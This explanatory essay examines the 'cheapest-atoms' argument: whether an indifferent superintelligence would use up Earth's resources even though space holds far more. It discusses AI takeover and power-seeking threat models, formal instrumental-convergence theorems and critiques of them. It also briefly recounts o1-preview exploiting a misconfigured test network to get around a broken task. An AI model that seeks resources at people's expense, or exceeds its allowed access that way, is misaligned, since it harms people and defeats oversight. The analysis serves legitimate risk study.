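# Would an AI use up Earth when space holds far more? The cheapest-atoms argument and its assumptions

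## What is the cheapest-atoms argument?

The cheapest-atoms argument is the argument that a very powerful artificial intelligence would begin with the material and energy that are nearest and easiest to get, which means Earth's, and would have no reason to stop before people could no longer live here. It responds to a question newcomers to the subject often ask, which is why such an AI would bother with Earth when it might go elsewhere and leave people in peace. Nearly all the material and energy in the solar system is somewhere else. The Sun holds more than 99.8 per cent of the mass, while Earth holds about three parts in a million and catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light. "Cheapest-atoms argument" is a descriptive label, as the writers who use the argument have not settled on a name for it.

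### Four terms

A superintelligence is an AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task, including engineering and strategy. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines the term slightly more widely, as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic and military ones. MIRI is a research organisation that expects superintelligence to end in human extinction unless governments intervene. The wider definition matters here because the argument concerns an AI that can run mines, power plants and rockets without human help, and that people cannot stop.

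An indifferent AI has goals that give no weight to whether people or other life on Earth survive. It differs from a hostile AI, which would seek out people to harm them.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would want many of the same means. An AI built to prove theorems and an AI built to make paperclips would both benefit from more electricity and computers. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) that suitably strategic and intelligent agents that plan in suitable ways will by default have incentives to gain and keep power, because power helps them pursue their objectives. Other considerations can outweigh this incentive, and a system that does not plan may not have it.

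A Dyson swarm is a very large number of solar collectors that orbit the Sun and catch much or all of its light. It is the standard example of what an AI might build once it has industry in space. It also complicates the question of whether an AI would use up Earth, since a complete swarm could leave Earth in the dark even if no machines landed there.

### The five premises

The argument has five premises and a conclusion.

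1. The AI can always use more resources.
2. It is indifferent to life on Earth.
3. It starts on Earth, and its machines are there.
4. Earth's material and energy are at first cheaper to get than any elsewhere.
5. Taking them yields more than it costs, and does not stop the AI from also going to space.

Therefore the AI uses Earth until people cannot live there.

Premises 1 and 2 are about the AI's goals. Premise 3 is a physical fact about where people build computers. Premise 4 is also physical because it depends on distance and gravity, although the effort needed to overcome them depends on what machines the AI has. Premise 5 is economic. Someone could therefore accept all the physical premises, or both premises about the AI's goals, and still reject the conclusion.

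Premise 1 is stronger than instrumental convergence, which implies that an AI has a reason to acquire resources but not how much it would want. If a few gigawatts completely satisfied an AI's goals, it would have no use for the rest of the planet. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, addresses this possibility in his 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. His simplest reply is that if a company built an AI that escaped into the woods with one small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. If that company gave up, a competitor would continue. He also argues that an agent that settles for a good enough result might still build a successor that does not settle, because building one can be a way to get a good enough result. Finally, he points out that if an AI's goals have a hundred parts, only one needs to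 be unlimited for the AI to do a little better with one more unit of energy.

The commercial reply shows that somebody will probably build an ambitious AI, and one may be enough if nothing restrains it. The technical replies are sketches, which Yudkowsky offers with some hesitation. They give reasons to doubt that contentment would last, but they do not prove that training produces goals with an unlimited part.

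His evidence from an actual system is even weaker for this purpose. During a security test at OpenAI, the model o1-preview had to break into software and retrieve a hidden text, but the software failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the software with a command that printed the text. The model was tenacious, but its task had an end point, and persistence in finishing a limited task is different from having a use for unlimited resources.

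Premise 2 does not follow from the claim that intelligence alone doesn't make an AI kind. The economist Bryan Caplan, replying to a list of Yudkowsky's statements about AI, readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" (Caplan 2016). But an AI could fail to be nice and still place some small value on human survival, which would make premise 2 false. MIRI argues that present methods cannot reliably give an AI a lasting concern for worthwhile things, because training tends to instil stand-ins for the intended goal. It compares this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar and fat that once tracked good nutrition but now leads them to junk food. If that is right, developers cannot count on an AI caring about people, but its unintended goals might still include some concern for them. Much of the later dispute is about whether an AI would care about people very little or not at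 all.

Premise 3 needs little defence, at least for an AI's first years, because its data centres, its power stations and any factories it took over would be on Earth.

Premise 4 has a human precedent. Mining companies dig in Australia even though they know that asteroids hold a great deal of metal. But this only shows what is cheap for people, who have to breathe and who launch very little. An AI's costs could fall faster in space than on the ground. The words "at first" in the premise allow for this, because they don't require Earth to stay the cheapest source for ever.

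Because of that concession, the argument depends more on premise 5 than its name suggests. If Earth's atoms are easier to get, that explains why the AI would start here, but not by itself why it would keep using Earth after space had become the better source. The argument explains that with premise 5, the claim that a resource worth taking stays worth taking however much the AI already has. The premise must hold for each further portion of Earth until people can no longer live here. The AI would stop before then if taking more brought no gain, or if leaving the rest alone brought it something it valued more.

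The conclusion does not require the AI to want human bodies, which contain a trivial share of Earth's material. People need breathable air, farmland, and temperatures within a narrow range. An AI that covered the land with solar panels and factories, or warmed the air with heat from its machines, would remove those conditions as a side effect. People have destroyed the habitats of many species in the same way, usually without wanting to.

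The argument needs all five premises to be true, so doubt about any of them weakens it. Carlsmith divides a related argument into six steps, gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, and multiplies them. In 2021 he put the total probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 per cent, which he raised to more than 10 per cent a year later. His argument ends when people have permanently lost power to AI systems, whether or not those systems then use up the planet. The cheapest-atoms argument begins roughly there, and the same method applies to it. If premise 3 is certain and each of the other four has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the probability that all five are true is about 41 per cent. With 90 per cent for each, it is about 66 per cent. These inputs are only illustrations, and a low result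 would not mean that people are safe, since an AI could have other reasons to act against them, such as keeping them from building a rival.

### Instead of space, before space, as well as space

Much of the disagreement about Earth and space comes from confusing three claims. The first is that an AI would use Earth *instead of* space, neglecting the far larger supply there. The second is that it would use Earth *before* space, drawing on Earth's materials for its first big projects. The third is that it would use Earth *as well as* space, in whatever order, so its expansion to the asteroids would not spare Earth.

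None of the five premises implies that an AI would use Earth instead of space, and premise 5 explicitly has the AI going to space too. The size of space would be a good objection if they did, because it would be strange for a superintelligence to ignore more than 99.99 per cent of the available matter. But an AI could use both, just as a steel company with an iron mine next to its furnaces may also open a much larger mine abroad. The new mine gives the company no reason to close the old one while the old one is still profitable.

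"Before" comes from premises 3 and 4, and it is mainly a claim about time. If it is true, the damage could arrive within the AI's first years of industrial growth, well before a Dyson swarm exists. The AI would almost certainly use some material from Earth first, because the first rockets and the machines they carry have to be made of it. But it might need very little, since it could launch a few machines that build more of themselves and do nearly all its growing elsewhere. The important claim is that the AI would take a large part of what it needs from Earth before turning to space. Only estimates of energy, transport and speed can settle whether it would.

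The "as well as" claim comes from premise 5 and the two premises about goals. It is false if the AI loses nothing by sparing Earth, or if it values an intact Earth more than the material. Early on, an AI with a fixed number of machines has to choose between Earth and space, because an excavator working in Australia can't also mine an asteroid. This conflict fades as the machines multiply, and a few years of growth on Earth might even speed up the move into space by supplying the rockets.

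What happens to people depends on which of the two claims is true. If only "before" holds, the AI uses part of Earth, moves its industry into space and stops using the planet, so people might survive on what is left. If only "as well as" holds, people get a respite of unknown length until the machines come back for Earth or collectors around the Sun cut off its light. If both hold, the AI uses up Earth soon. Neither claim requires the AI to use Earth instead of space.

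### Where the argument comes from

The dispute began before the sentence that made it famous. In March 1999 a participant in an online discussion, Billy Brown, wrote that he could not see a superintelligence caring about anything as prosaic as its supply of atoms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom disagreed in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (1999). He wrote that if the AI were better off with people's atoms than without them, "however slightly", then everyone could be dead, unless people had been wise enough to make sure that it was ethical. His reply contains premises 2 and 5 in outline. Two days later, Brown (1999) replied that a superintelligence would probably migrate to somewhere more exotic, such as the surface of a neutron star. This is an early instance of the expectation that AIs will leave.

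Nine years later, Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). Yudkowsky wrote that an AI "neither hates you, nor loves you, but you are made out of atoms that ...". Many readers know the slightly different wording in the draft on his website (Yudkowsky, 2008).

In its original chapter, the sentence is about all the matter in the solar system, though people often quote it as if it were about Earth's resources in particular. Yudkowsky had just described an AI with molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom and can copy themselves. He supposed that such an AI could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goals, including Earth, unless it took account of the effect on living things. In the three-way division above, this is a case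 of "as well as". The scenario doesn't depend on which atoms are cheapest, and at the speed he imagined it hardly needs to, because in his illustration the AI gets from its first scientific breakthrough to working nanotechnology in about a week. Premise 4 becomes important once expansion takes years or decades, because the order in which an AI uses its sources then determines how long people have.

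Yudkowsky later put the point in economic terms. In the list that Caplan quoted, leaving a person alive "represents an opportunity cost" to an AI that makes paperclips. An opportunity cost is what someone gives up by not putting a thing to its best alternative use. By this reasoning, an AI would kill people even without a motive against them if it had another use for what they are made of or live on and no reason of its own to forgo that use.

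The short answer newcomers now get is that a superintelligence could use both Earth and the stars, and that Earth's material is quicker to reach. AISafety.info, a website where specialists and volunteers answer questions about AI risk, describes what would follow in *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?*. The article responds to forecasters who doubted that an AI could kill everyone, because people live in so many remote places and an AI would have little reason to pursue those who posed no threat. It accepts that an AI might not pursue them, but argues that an AI in uncontested control could expand its industry until it reached the limits of matter and energy in the solar system, and that remoteness would not protect people from that. The AI might cover Earth's surface with data centres and power plants and leave it too hot for life, chill the planet to make its computers more efficient,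 or take it apart for material.

These are possible end states, and the article does not estimate how likely each is or how soon it might come. It lists the conditions under which people could survive: nobody builds a superintelligence, its makers align it with human values, they keep control of it, or someone stops it partway through its takeover. The remaining possibility is that the AI ends up caring "just a little bit" about people, perhaps through some sort of deal. In that case, premise 2 would be false even though the AI had full control of the planet, with its machines on Earth and easily obtained material all around them.

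## Why do some people expect AIs to leave Earth for space?

An early argument that machines would move to space starts from the same idea about cost as the cheapest-atoms argument. Charles Platt's *Superhumanism* (1995), an interview for *Wired*, sets out the views of Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon who expected robots to be as smart as people by 2040. In Platt's paraphrase, robots would try to get energy and raw materials as cheaply as possible, with as little regulation as possible, and could best do so by moving some of their operations off the planet.

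The plan needs only a small "seed colony". Robots do not breathe, zero gravity does not disorient them, and shielding protects them from radiation. A few of them could mine the asteroid belt, run on sunlight and build everything they needed, including copies of themselves. They would drop finished goods to Earth or radio back the results of research too dangerous to do there. At this stage people still control the companies that own the robots, and most of the robots are on Earth.

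Then a company goes out of business and leaves its research division in space with nobody in charge. Moravec called the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". The abandoned machines compete with one another, turn the local material into more machines and take all the sunlight they can reach. They soon outgrow the machines on Earth, spread back towards the planet and are eventually tempted to use it. Moravec doubted that humanity would last long after that, but he was untroubled because he regarded the robots as humanity's descendants.

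So his machines go to space first, but they later come back and use up Earth too. Premise 4, that Earth's resources are at first the cheapest, is false in this story. People die anyway because premise 5, that Earth remains worth taking, still holds when the machines return.

Later writers are more hopeful and give four reasons for expecting AIs to leave Earth: space has far more resources, it suits machines better, people cannot interfere there, and machines may not need what people need. Most of these reasons explain why AIs would go to space, but not why they would leave Earth alone.

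### The quantity of resources

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, known for his early work on neural networks, has argued for at least a decade that AIs will expand into space because most resources are there. Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s* reports a 2016 talk in which he predicted that there would be trillions of self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt by 2050, and that AI would have colonised the galaxy a few million years later. TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017) describes a summit that year at which he said AIs would realise that most resources lie outside "our thin film of biosphere". Schmidhuber (2024), in *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, added that AIs that set their own goals will go where most of the matter and energy is to build more and bigger AIs.

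Schmidhuber's date depends on robots that do not exist yet. In the same 2024 talk, he said that no AI-driven robot could do what a twelve-year-old can do with a football. *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026) reports his view that once robots can operate the tools and machines that now need people, they can build more robots, and a "civilization of machines" becomes possible. He still held the larger view in a May 2026 lecture, where his message was that AI does not necessarily mean the end of humanity, according to Media Marketing's *While the world is discovering ChatGPT, Jürgen Schmidhuber is already talking about colonizing the galaxy* (2026).

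The larger quantity of resources in space is a good reason to expect an AI to go there, but it doesn't undermine any of the five premises. It even relies on premise 1, since only an AI that can always use more would have much interest in a whole asteroid belt. Such an AI is also the least likely to leave a planet unused. Yudkowsky reports that people who want faster AI development often infer from the size of the solar system that superintelligences will leave Earth alone. That inference also requires a reason for an AI with plenty of resources elsewhere to forgo Earth's.

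Schmidhuber himself has given a reason to doubt that step. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he wrote that users would give self-improving AIs many different goals, often partly in conflict with human ones, and that physics and the supply of resources would decide which AIs multiplied. In such a competition, an AI that used Earth as well as the asteroids would have slightly more resources for multiplying than one that left Earth alone.

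The usual reply to the argument from quantity is that cost decides where people dig, as it did with the Australian mines, and that getting material from space has so far been too expensive. NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission cost more than a billion dollars and brought back about 120 grams of the asteroid Bennu in 2023.

Defenders of the view answer that machines do not share human limits. The space-exploration blog Centauri Dreams points out that robotic missions are much cheaper because they need no life support, and describes a proposal for self-replicating robots that would begin on the Moon and expand to the asteroid belt. But OSIRIS-REx was expensive even without a crew, partly because every kilogram of the spacecraft was launched from Earth and because its whole purpose was to bring something back. A seed colony would make most of its equipment on the spot, and an AI could use the metal where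 it found it, whereas people mostly want metal on Earth. These two differences matter more than life support, and they make human mining a poor guide to what an AI with self-copying machines would do. They do not show that mining in space would be cheaper than mining on Earth, because the same machines would also make mining in Australia cheaper.

### Earth as a place for machines

Tipler (2015) draws the most confident conclusion, that AIs "will leave the Earth, and never look back". Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, wrote the essay, *AI's Will Save Us All*, for the website Edge. He argues that the Sun will one day engulf Earth, and that AIs can adapt to living elsewhere but humans cannot. He expects AIs to settle the Moon and Mars or perhaps take such bodies apart. He sees no reason for violence between AIs and people, because people live in a thin shell of oxygen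 around one small planet while AIs will have the entire universe. He compares AIs to the early humans who left the East African Rift Valley, and asks whether anyone wants to go back.

Tipler's comparison with human migration works against him. People spread from East Africa across the world without abandoning it, and millions live in the Rift Valley today. In the early twentieth century, some descendants of those who left returned as British settlers and took much of the best farmland in the Kenyan part of the valley from the people who lived there. Tipler is also optimistic because he expects AIs to be born with the non-violent attitude of scientists. That addresses the worry that AIs will be hostile, but the cheapest-atoms argument requires only that they be indifferent.

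A similar idea appears in the search for alien life. Tomaswick (2026), in *Superintelligent AI in space could explain the Fermi Paradox*, reports on a paper suggesting that we have found no advanced aliens because they have handed cosmic exploration over to superintelligent AI. This explanation leaves open what happens to the planet the AIs leave.

Hardly anyone disputes that space is less hostile to machines than it is to people. This is easy to confuse with the separate claim that space is better for machines than Earth is, and only that claim would threaten premise 4.

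Space has some advantages for machines. Above the atmosphere, a solar panel facing the Sun receives about 1,360 watts per square metre, and in a suitable orbit it does so nearly all the time. A square metre of Earth's surface receives less than 200 watts, averaged over night, cloud and the seasons. On Earth, oxygen and water also corrode metal, storms break things, and gravity limits how large and light a structure can be. But Earth is still a fairly good place to run a factory. Air and water carry heat away from computers, which in a vacuum can lose it only by radiating it, and the atmosphere shields chips from most cosmic radiation. Earth also has ores that geological processes have already concentrated.

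*In 30 Months, the Cheapest Place for AI Will Be Space* (Harvey, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, expects space to be the cheapest place for AI by about the middle of 2028. *Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth* (Ma, 2026) reports his forecast that this will happen within five years. Musk would profit from the launches, and neither date has arrived. If he is right, the energy half of premise 4 could fail before any superintelligence exists. The material half would still hold, because satellites launched from Earth are made of Earth's materials, and for some years a boom in orbit would increase demand for mines and factories on the ground.

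Even if Earth is a worse site for industry than space, that only gives an AI a reason to go to space early and put most of its industry there, not a reason to leave Earth unused. A worse source is still worth using as long as it yields more than it takes to exploit. Earth would be spared only if conditions here were so bad that machines used up more than they produced, which would also refute premise 5. Mines and power stations already run at a profit despite rust and bad weather, and an AI's machines would presumably do better.

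### Human rules and resistance

In Moravec's scenario, Earth is expensive partly because of people. He wanted to tax the robot-run companies to pay everyone a lifetime income, break up the largest ones under antitrust law, and have law-abiding companies suppress any that went rogue. The asteroid belt has no rules about pollution, noise or safety. An AI that wanted cheap material would take these taxes and restrictions into account, so it might start in space even if gravity and distance favoured Earth.

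Kornetzke (2026) makes a similar argument in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence* about an AI that regards people as a threat. He shares the concern about superintelligence but objects to writers who go straight from the idea that an AI could become vastly more intelligent than people to the conclusion that it may eventually exterminate them. Such an AI could negotiate with people, deter them, make itself indispensable or isolate itself, and he asks why it would stay if Earth itself became the problem. This is a fair objection to anyone who treats extermination as the only option, but it does not show that the AI would prefer to leave. An AI that left would also still have to consider what people might build after it had gone.

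Human resistance makes Earth's resources harder to take, so it counts against premises 4 and 5, but only while people are able to resist. The cheapest-atoms argument is about an AI that people cannot stop, and rules and police would barely hinder such an AI. A weaker AI has more reason to leave but is less able to, because people control the rockets, launch sites and factories on Earth that it would need.

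There could be an intermediate period when an AI is strong enough to run a colony in space but too weak to take over Earth, and people on Earth might be quite safe from it during that time. Moravec's abandoned research division, which reached space with human permission, is in this position. His machines return once they have outgrown everything on Earth, because the reason they stayed away no longer applies.

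### Different needs

Machines might compete with people for resources even though they don't need food or breathable air. In a passage from *My thoughts on AI safety*, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk*, the economist Noah Smith (2025) grants that a superintelligence could use all the world's water, energy, land and minerals, but he doubts that it would want to.

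Smith questions local nonsatiation, the assumption in economics that, whatever someone has, some slightly different bundle of goods would be better. An AI that could rewrite its own goals, he says, could bring itself to a "bliss point", where nothing more would increase its satisfaction. The assumption would then fail, and the AI would have no use for unlimited energy or land. He sees humans moving in the same direction, since consumption of goods in rich societies has levelled off while spending has moved to services. He suggests giving fairly smart AIs the ability to change their goals, so that they can make themselves content and harmless.

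This argument challenges premise 1. If it is correct, the AI would leave both Earth and the asteroids alone. A contented AI has no reason to go anywhere, so it would stay small and remain on Earth.

Whether an AI would choose contentment depends on what it already wants. An AI that wants more paperclips to exist can foresee that rewriting itself to want nothing would lead to fewer paperclips, so the change would work against its current goal. The rewrite appeals only to an AI that cares about its own satisfaction, and even that AI might want a lot of equipment to prevent anyone from ever interrupting it. As for the human trend, consumption in rich societies has levelled off, but at a very high level.

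AIs might also want knowledge more than material. Moravec thought robots would be interested in people as their origin, and Schmidhuber expects the same of future AI scientists. If they are right, an AI would place some value on human civilisation, which bears on premise 2. But an AI could be interested in people without wanting to keep them alive. Platt reports that Moravec's machines take over the planet and then satisfy their curiosity by simulating human civilisation in every detail.

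Smith's second proposal, which does not depend on AIs being contented, is a policy of speeding up the development of space so that AIs and people compete less for scarce resources. Musk and Jeff Bezos are already trying to put data centres there. Faster development would make premise 4 false sooner. If cheap industry already existed in orbit when a powerful AI appeared, the AI would have less need to expand across Earth first, and people would gain time. They would gain more than time only if having more of space made the AI want less of Earth. That is likely if its wants are limited, or in the early years if it has too few machines to work in both places. An AI with unlimited wants and machines that multiply would use both, and with industry already in space, its collectors could also block Earth's sunlight sooner.

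## Does plenty elsewhere give an AI a reason to leave Earth alone?

An AI with the whole solar system available might still use Earth, even though it would hardly need it. Its decision would depend on the marginal gain, which is what one more unit of a resource adds minus what the AI uses up to get it, however much it already holds. Similarly, a farmer with a thousand hectares of wheat decides whether to harvest the last one by comparing what the grain will sell for with the cost of fuel and labour, regardless of the other 999. If that hectare is so steep that harvesting it costs more than the grain is worth, he leaves it standing.

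Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, apply this reasoning to Tipler's expectation that AIs will leave people alone. They accept that cooling computers may be easier in space and collecting sunlight easier in the asteroid belt, but argue that an AI would still strip Earth too unless the effort outweighed the gain. They doubt it would, since a square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day and people, using their own tools, already get more out of the planet than they put in.

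An AI with more resources might value each additional unit less, as a person values a tenth coat less than the first. This alone does little to change whether it collects more, because the resources it uses to do so are also worth less to it. If it uses three joules to collect ten, it gains seven whether it started with a hundred or a trillion. Having plenty matters when the AI weighs resources against something else, such as a slight concern for people. If that concern stays the same while additional resources matter less and less, the concern can eventually outweigh them.

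### The billionaire's $77

Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the point about marginal gain with the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, which he puts at $170 billion. The fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth, taken from that fortune, would be $77.18. Arnault's wealth is no reason to expect him to send a stranger $77, and the Sun's size is likewise no reason to expect an AI building a Dyson swarm to leave a gap for sunlight to reach Earth.

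Yudkowsky means the analogy narrowly. He isn't claiming that Arnault has never done any good, and he agrees that Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted one. Wanting the cookie would explain the purchase far better than his fortune would. So the analogy refutes only the inference that people an AI doesn't care about are safe because the solar system is large, and it isn't evidence about whether an AI will care about them.

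Giving at random would not help much either. If Arnault gave $77 at a time to causes picked at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are far more possible causes than that. This part of the argument is less convincing for AIs, because Earth would not be a random cause to a machine that people had built and trained on human writing.

Yudkowsky also argues that an AI that cared about people would not need a large solar system to look after them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive could get by on some 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that reaches Earth. He concludes that the size of the solar system adds nothing to the argument for safety. That goes slightly too far. A larger solar system would not make an AI care about people, but it could make a weak concern sufficient, because leaving the same gap in its swarm of solar collectors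 to let sunlight reach Earth would give up a smaller share of the AI's total energy.

The analogy also suits sunlight better than mining. An AI that leaves a gap in a swarm gives up sunlight it could easily collect, whereas digging up a continent takes work. Billionaires pass up $77 all the time when earning it would take an afternoon, because their time is worth more elsewhere. An AI with few machines would have a similar reason to leave the continent alone. That reason no longer applies if the AI can build another machine for the job and the machine yields more resources than it uses.

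### An example with numbers

Suppose that each unit of Earth's resources takes more effort to get than the last, because the AI uses the richest ores and the sunniest land first. The first unit takes an effort of 1, the second 2, the third 3 and so on. Every unit from space takes 5. People die once the AI has taken more than two units from Earth. The table shows the outcome for three kinds of AI, and what happens if resources from space become easier to get.

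| The AI | Space costs 5 | Space costs 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Needs 20 units in total | Takes at least four from Earth; people die | Takes two from Earth; people survive |
| Can always use more, and values each unit at 10 | Takes nine from Earth; people die | Takes nine from Earth; people die |
| The same, but starts with few machines | Takes four from Earth first; people die early | Takes two from Earth, then turns to space; people die later |

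The AI that needs 20 units buys the cheapest 20. If each unit from space costs 5, it takes the Earth units that cost 1, 2, 3 and 4, and can take the fifth from either place. If each unit from space costs 2.5, the third Earth unit costs more than one from space, so the AI takes only two from Earth and people live. The amount of resources in space doesn't affect this choice, as long as there is enough to meet the AI's needs. If space held a million times more at a cost of 5 per unit, the AI would still take the third unit from Earth.

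The second AI has no order to fill, so it takes every Earth unit that costs less than the 10 it is worth. That means nine units, since the tenth would only break even. It would take the ninth even if space cost nothing, because that unit would still bring a gain of 1. Stopping after two would mean losing the gains on the third to the ninth, which are 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, or 28 altogether. If the AI also takes a million units from space at a gain of 5 each, that loss is less than a thousandth of one per cent of its total gain, but an indifferent AI has no reason to accept it.

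The third AI doesn't have enough machine-days for every worthwhile job, so it starts with the jobs that yield the most per machine-day. If a unit from space takes 5 machine-days, the AI spends its first ten on four Earth units, and people die after the sixth machine-day. If a unit from space takes 2.5, the AI turns to space after two Earth units and leaves the third for later. The number of machine-days a unit from space takes therefore determines the order of the jobs and how long people have. The AI returns to Earth once it has enough machines for every worthwhile job, or once the easy sites in space run out. At least one of these should eventually happen, because the machines copy themselves and the solar system is finite.

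### A general proof and its conditions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a version of the second case without assuming particular figures for how hard resources are to obtain. Their model divides the universe into regions. At each step, an agent chooses an action for every region, which changes that region's state. The agent also divides a stock of resources among the regions. Some actions require certain resources, and actions can consume or produce resources. Resources include technology as well as energy and matter, so the model can represent space travel by keeping distant regions out of reach until the agent has the means to get there. The agent scores each region by its final state and follows a plan that maximizes the total score.

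An agent is indifferent to a region, here Earth, if it gives that region the same score whatever happens there. A "cheap lunch" is a course of action in one region that may need resources at first, but returns them all and at some point produces more. Solar panels are the standard example, because they take energy to make and later return it.

The first theorem shows only that if a cheap lunch on Earth needs no resources beyond those the agent's best plan leaves idle, then some equally good plan takes resources from Earth. The agent would lose nothing by following that plan, but it might not choose to.

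The second theorem shows when the agent has a reason to take resources from Earth. Let *u* be the highest total that the agent can reach in all the other regions without anything from Earth. If a cheap lunch on Earth would supply the resources for a plan that scores more than *u* in those regions, then every optimal plan takes resources from Earth. This is because a plan that takes nothing from Earth scores at most *u* elsewhere, and Earth's own score is the same either way, so the plan that uses Earth always has a higher total.

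*u* already includes everything the agent could do with the resources of space, so a larger supply in space raises *u*. That protects Earth only if *u* becomes so high that nothing from Earth could improve on it, and at that point the agent has no further use for resources. So abundance in space alone doesn't protect Earth from an agent that can always use more, unless acquiring Earth's resources uses up too much for them to count as a cheap lunch.

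A third theorem covers an agent that cares somewhat about Earth. If the best state of Earth is worth *d* more to the agent than the worst, the agent still takes resources whenever doing so lifts its total elsewhere above *u* + *d*. In the example with prices, an AI that valued human survival at more than 28 would stop after two units.

These theorems establish less than the cheapest-atoms argument needs. They show only that the agent takes something from Earth, and they would hold even if it dug a single mine. Concluding that the planet becomes unlivable also requires premise 5, that every further portion of Earth is worth taking. The model scores only the final state, so it doesn't show whether the agent uses Earth before space. A cheap lunch by definition causes no permanent losses, so the theorems don't cover an expansion on Earth that used up fuel or provoked a war.

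Benson-Tilsen and Soares get a more drastic result from a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of *m* bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or spent. The agent can burn a bit to gain one unit of energy, which leaves the bit permanently spent, or use one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If it is indifferent to the human region and the other regions contain at least *m* zeros, every optimal plan burns all or all but one of the human region's bits.

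The condition about zeros plays the same role as premise 1. If the human region had a thousand bits and the other regions had only five zeros between them, the agent could burn five bits, fix the five zeros and stop. The toy world may also be more dangerous for people than the solar system, because the human region is the only one the agent can burn without losing anything it values. A real AI would probably be as indifferent to the asteroids as to Earth, so if its needs were limited, it could meet them from the asteroids.

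In the Bit Universe, even an agent that cares about the human region turns the bits there into 1s or burns them, and leaves at most one 0. If people would have preferred some zeros, the agent's interest in their region doesn't help them.

### What the theorem doesn't show about real AIs

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the Vanderbilt University philosopher Thorstad (2024) accepts the mathematics but thinks it has little bearing on the danger from AI. He separates three claims, each harder to establish than the one before: that resources would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent will therefore pursue those resources, and that it will pursue them so far that people permanently lose control of their future. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's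 welfare.

He finds the results for indifferent agents plausible but unsurprising. He writes that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them to powder every morning. For agents that do care, he points out that somebody has to set the weight of the human region in the Bit Universe, and the designers could make it large. They could also give the AI a bounded utility function, which caps how good any outcome can be, or have it ignore any act that people would probably judge catastrophic.

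Most of these objections are about premise 2, that the AI is indifferent to life on Earth. The cheapest-atoms argument openly assumes indifference, so Thorstad's coffee-bean example supports it as a conditional claim: if an AI does not care about people, plenty elsewhere will not protect them. He rightly objects that the theorem gives no reason to think an AI would not care about people, but his remedies are easy only in the toy world. Developers don't set a weight for humanity when they train a present-day AI, and MIRI's case for premise 2 is that they don't know how to instil one reliably. An AI would avoid acts because people would judge them catastrophic only if it already cared about their judgement.

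A bounded utility function does not by itself make an AI content either. The AI's utility could keep approaching the upper bound without reaching it, so each further unit of resources would still be a slight improvement. But the improvements would become so small that a minor risk, or a minor concern for people, could outweigh them.

Thorstad also objects that such models combine a superintelligent grasp of strategy with very crude preferences. That is a fair criticism of the Bit Universe as a description of an AI, but it applies less to the second theorem, which allows the agent's preferences about each of the other regions to be arbitrarily complicated. The theorem requires only that the agent score the regions separately and add the scores. This would exclude, for example, an AI that valued the solar system as a whole and regarded Earth as part of it.

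In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney looks for a result that depends less on such assumptions. He replaces regions with a tree of choices and chance events, and supposes that we know almost nothing about what the agent wants. In his sense, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one path keeps open everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to take the first path. If that path extends the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to take it. Tarsney suggests extra energy or computing power might extend the range in this way, though he admits the connection is rather idealised.

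The result often fails when a choice closes some possibilities and opens others, as most real choices do. Tarsney proves that no measure of power ranks every pair of positions in a way that predicts what an agent with unknown goals will prefer. For example, an agent might face ten possible outcomes and have a choice of two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 25 per cent, leaving the other nine at about 8 per cent each. An agent that finds nine outcomes good and one terrible prefers the first position because it can rule out the terrible one. An agent that wants only one of the ten prefers the second because its chance of getting that outcome is 25 per cent instead of about 11.

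Choosing between Earth and space is a trade-off of this kind, at least for an AI that has few machines and can't use both. Earth might offer a faster start and space more room, and which the AI prefers would depend on its goals. But having both keeps open every option that space alone would, provided that taking Earth doesn't deprive the AI of anything it will miss. Tarsney's results therefore give stronger support to the claim that an AI would use Earth as well as space than to the claim that it would use Earth first.

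They also apply better to very powerful agents. Tarsney argues that nearly absolute power would tempt most agents in his model, except those that already expected to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to get it. An AI that had met nearly all its wants in space might be an exception. He does not claim that real AIs' goals will be anything like random.

### Taking everything may not be cheapest

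In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the idea that AIs look for the cheapest resources. Thompson supposes that an AI gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which people own. Whatever its final goal, the AI will do better by getting the zinc at the least cost, so nearly all AIs may have reason to economise. If governments can punish theft, buying the zinc is cheapest. If nobody can punish the AI, it may still do better by taxing people than by taking everything, because people who lose everything produce less afterwards.

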